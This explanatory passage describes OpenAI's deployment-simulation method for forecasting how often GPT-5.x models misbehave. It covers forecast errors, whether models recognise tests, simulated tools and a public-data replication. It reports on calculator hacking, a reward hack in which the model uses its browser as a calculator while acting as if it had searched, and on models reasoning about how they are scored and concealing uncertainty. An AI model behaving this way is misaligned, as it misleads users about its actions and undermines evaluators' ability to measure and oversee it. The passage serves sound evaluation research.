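Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. Williams and colleagues found it through an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. The method would therefore have revealed calculator hacking before release, even though the older conversations in the log contained no examples. This is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour, and they present it as limited evidence.

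The study's largest error for GPT-5.4 was its forecast for the same behaviour. The simulation gave a rate of 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, but the rate in use was 35.2, or 21 times as high. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall to less than a sixth of its previous level, but it more than tripled.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers ran a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 regenerated replies in its own conversations. This splits the error into two factors:

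forecast rate / actual rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / actual rate)

Except for the actual rate, the rates on the right are for replies regenerated by GPT-5.4. The first factor measures the effect of using old conversations, and the second measures the difference between the test environment and the product. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the environment's errors came mainly from a difference between the software that generated replies in the test and in the product, and they have since corrected it. Behaviour that involves a browser is also especially likely to change if the test's browser works differently from the product's.

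Changes in use over time are harder to correct for. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing conversations from the most recent weeks, and warn that their results do not show how well the method would work for a model with substantially new abilities.

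### Whether the model can tell

Using real conversations in a simulated test also makes it harder to recognise as a test. The researchers gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests. For six groups of standard tests, including coding problems and tests for deception, the share classified as tests ranged from 98.89% to 100%. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

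By the earlier formula for models that recognise tests, a difference of 0.26 percentage points would shift the measured rate by 0.26% of the gap between how the model behaves when it recognises a test and how it behaves otherwise. For the standard tests, the shift would be close to the whole gap.

A model's answers to questions may differ from what it considers while working, so the researchers also searched its written reasoning. The model reasoned about how people would oversee or score it in 0.076% of simulated conversations, 0.12% of real ones, and between 0.84% and 76% of standard tests. All these figures come from ordinary chats with one model.

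### Simulating the tools

An agent that writes software may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and send network requests. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using coding agents. They gave a judge model a real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and it had to pick the real one. With a basic tool simulator, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

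That result shows that one judge could not tell the difference, but a better judge might. The original record also helps least when the new model takes a different approach from the old one, which is when the new model's behaviour is hardest to predict. As a more direct check, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, and the simulated rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones to roughly within the margin of error. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5, then unreleased, would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

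### A version for outsiders

Deployment simulation depends on private conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, as a replacement. Its users received free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their chats released. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's traffic.

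Forecasts from the public data were rough, and 95% of them fell within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. In the main study's comparison of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the right rate. But calculator hacking is one of six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to tool use and longer tasks, and errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contain little of that kind of work.

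Outsiders usually cannot see a model's written reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing what the model had considered.

### Graded behaviour and benefit to users

OpenAI researchers ran these studies with the company's models, private records and graders. They published both favourable and unfavourable results, but no independent group has checked the forecasts against the same traffic. Comparing forecasts with live traffic also cannot detect misbehaviour that the graders overlook.

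The method can't find failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. To find rarer ones, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the uneven sampling. This correction would again use importance weights, but for conversations instead of replies.

The forecasts also cover only specified kinds of misbehaviour, and people want more from an assistant than the absence of these. A model that refused every request would produce almost no disallowed content but would not be useful. Two of the 20 categories cover encouraging delusions and emotional dependence, but none covers sycophancy as such, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update in 2025. A new grader could count flattering replies in the same simulated conversations, but it could not determine whether a user took the advice or whether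 the advice turned out well.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a more limited use of simulation at the digital bank Nubank. Before customers see a new version of its service agent, the bank tests it in simulated conversations, where any tool that would change an account returns an invented response. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The bank uses these results to discard or repair candidates, and bases deployment decisions on live evaluation with real customers.
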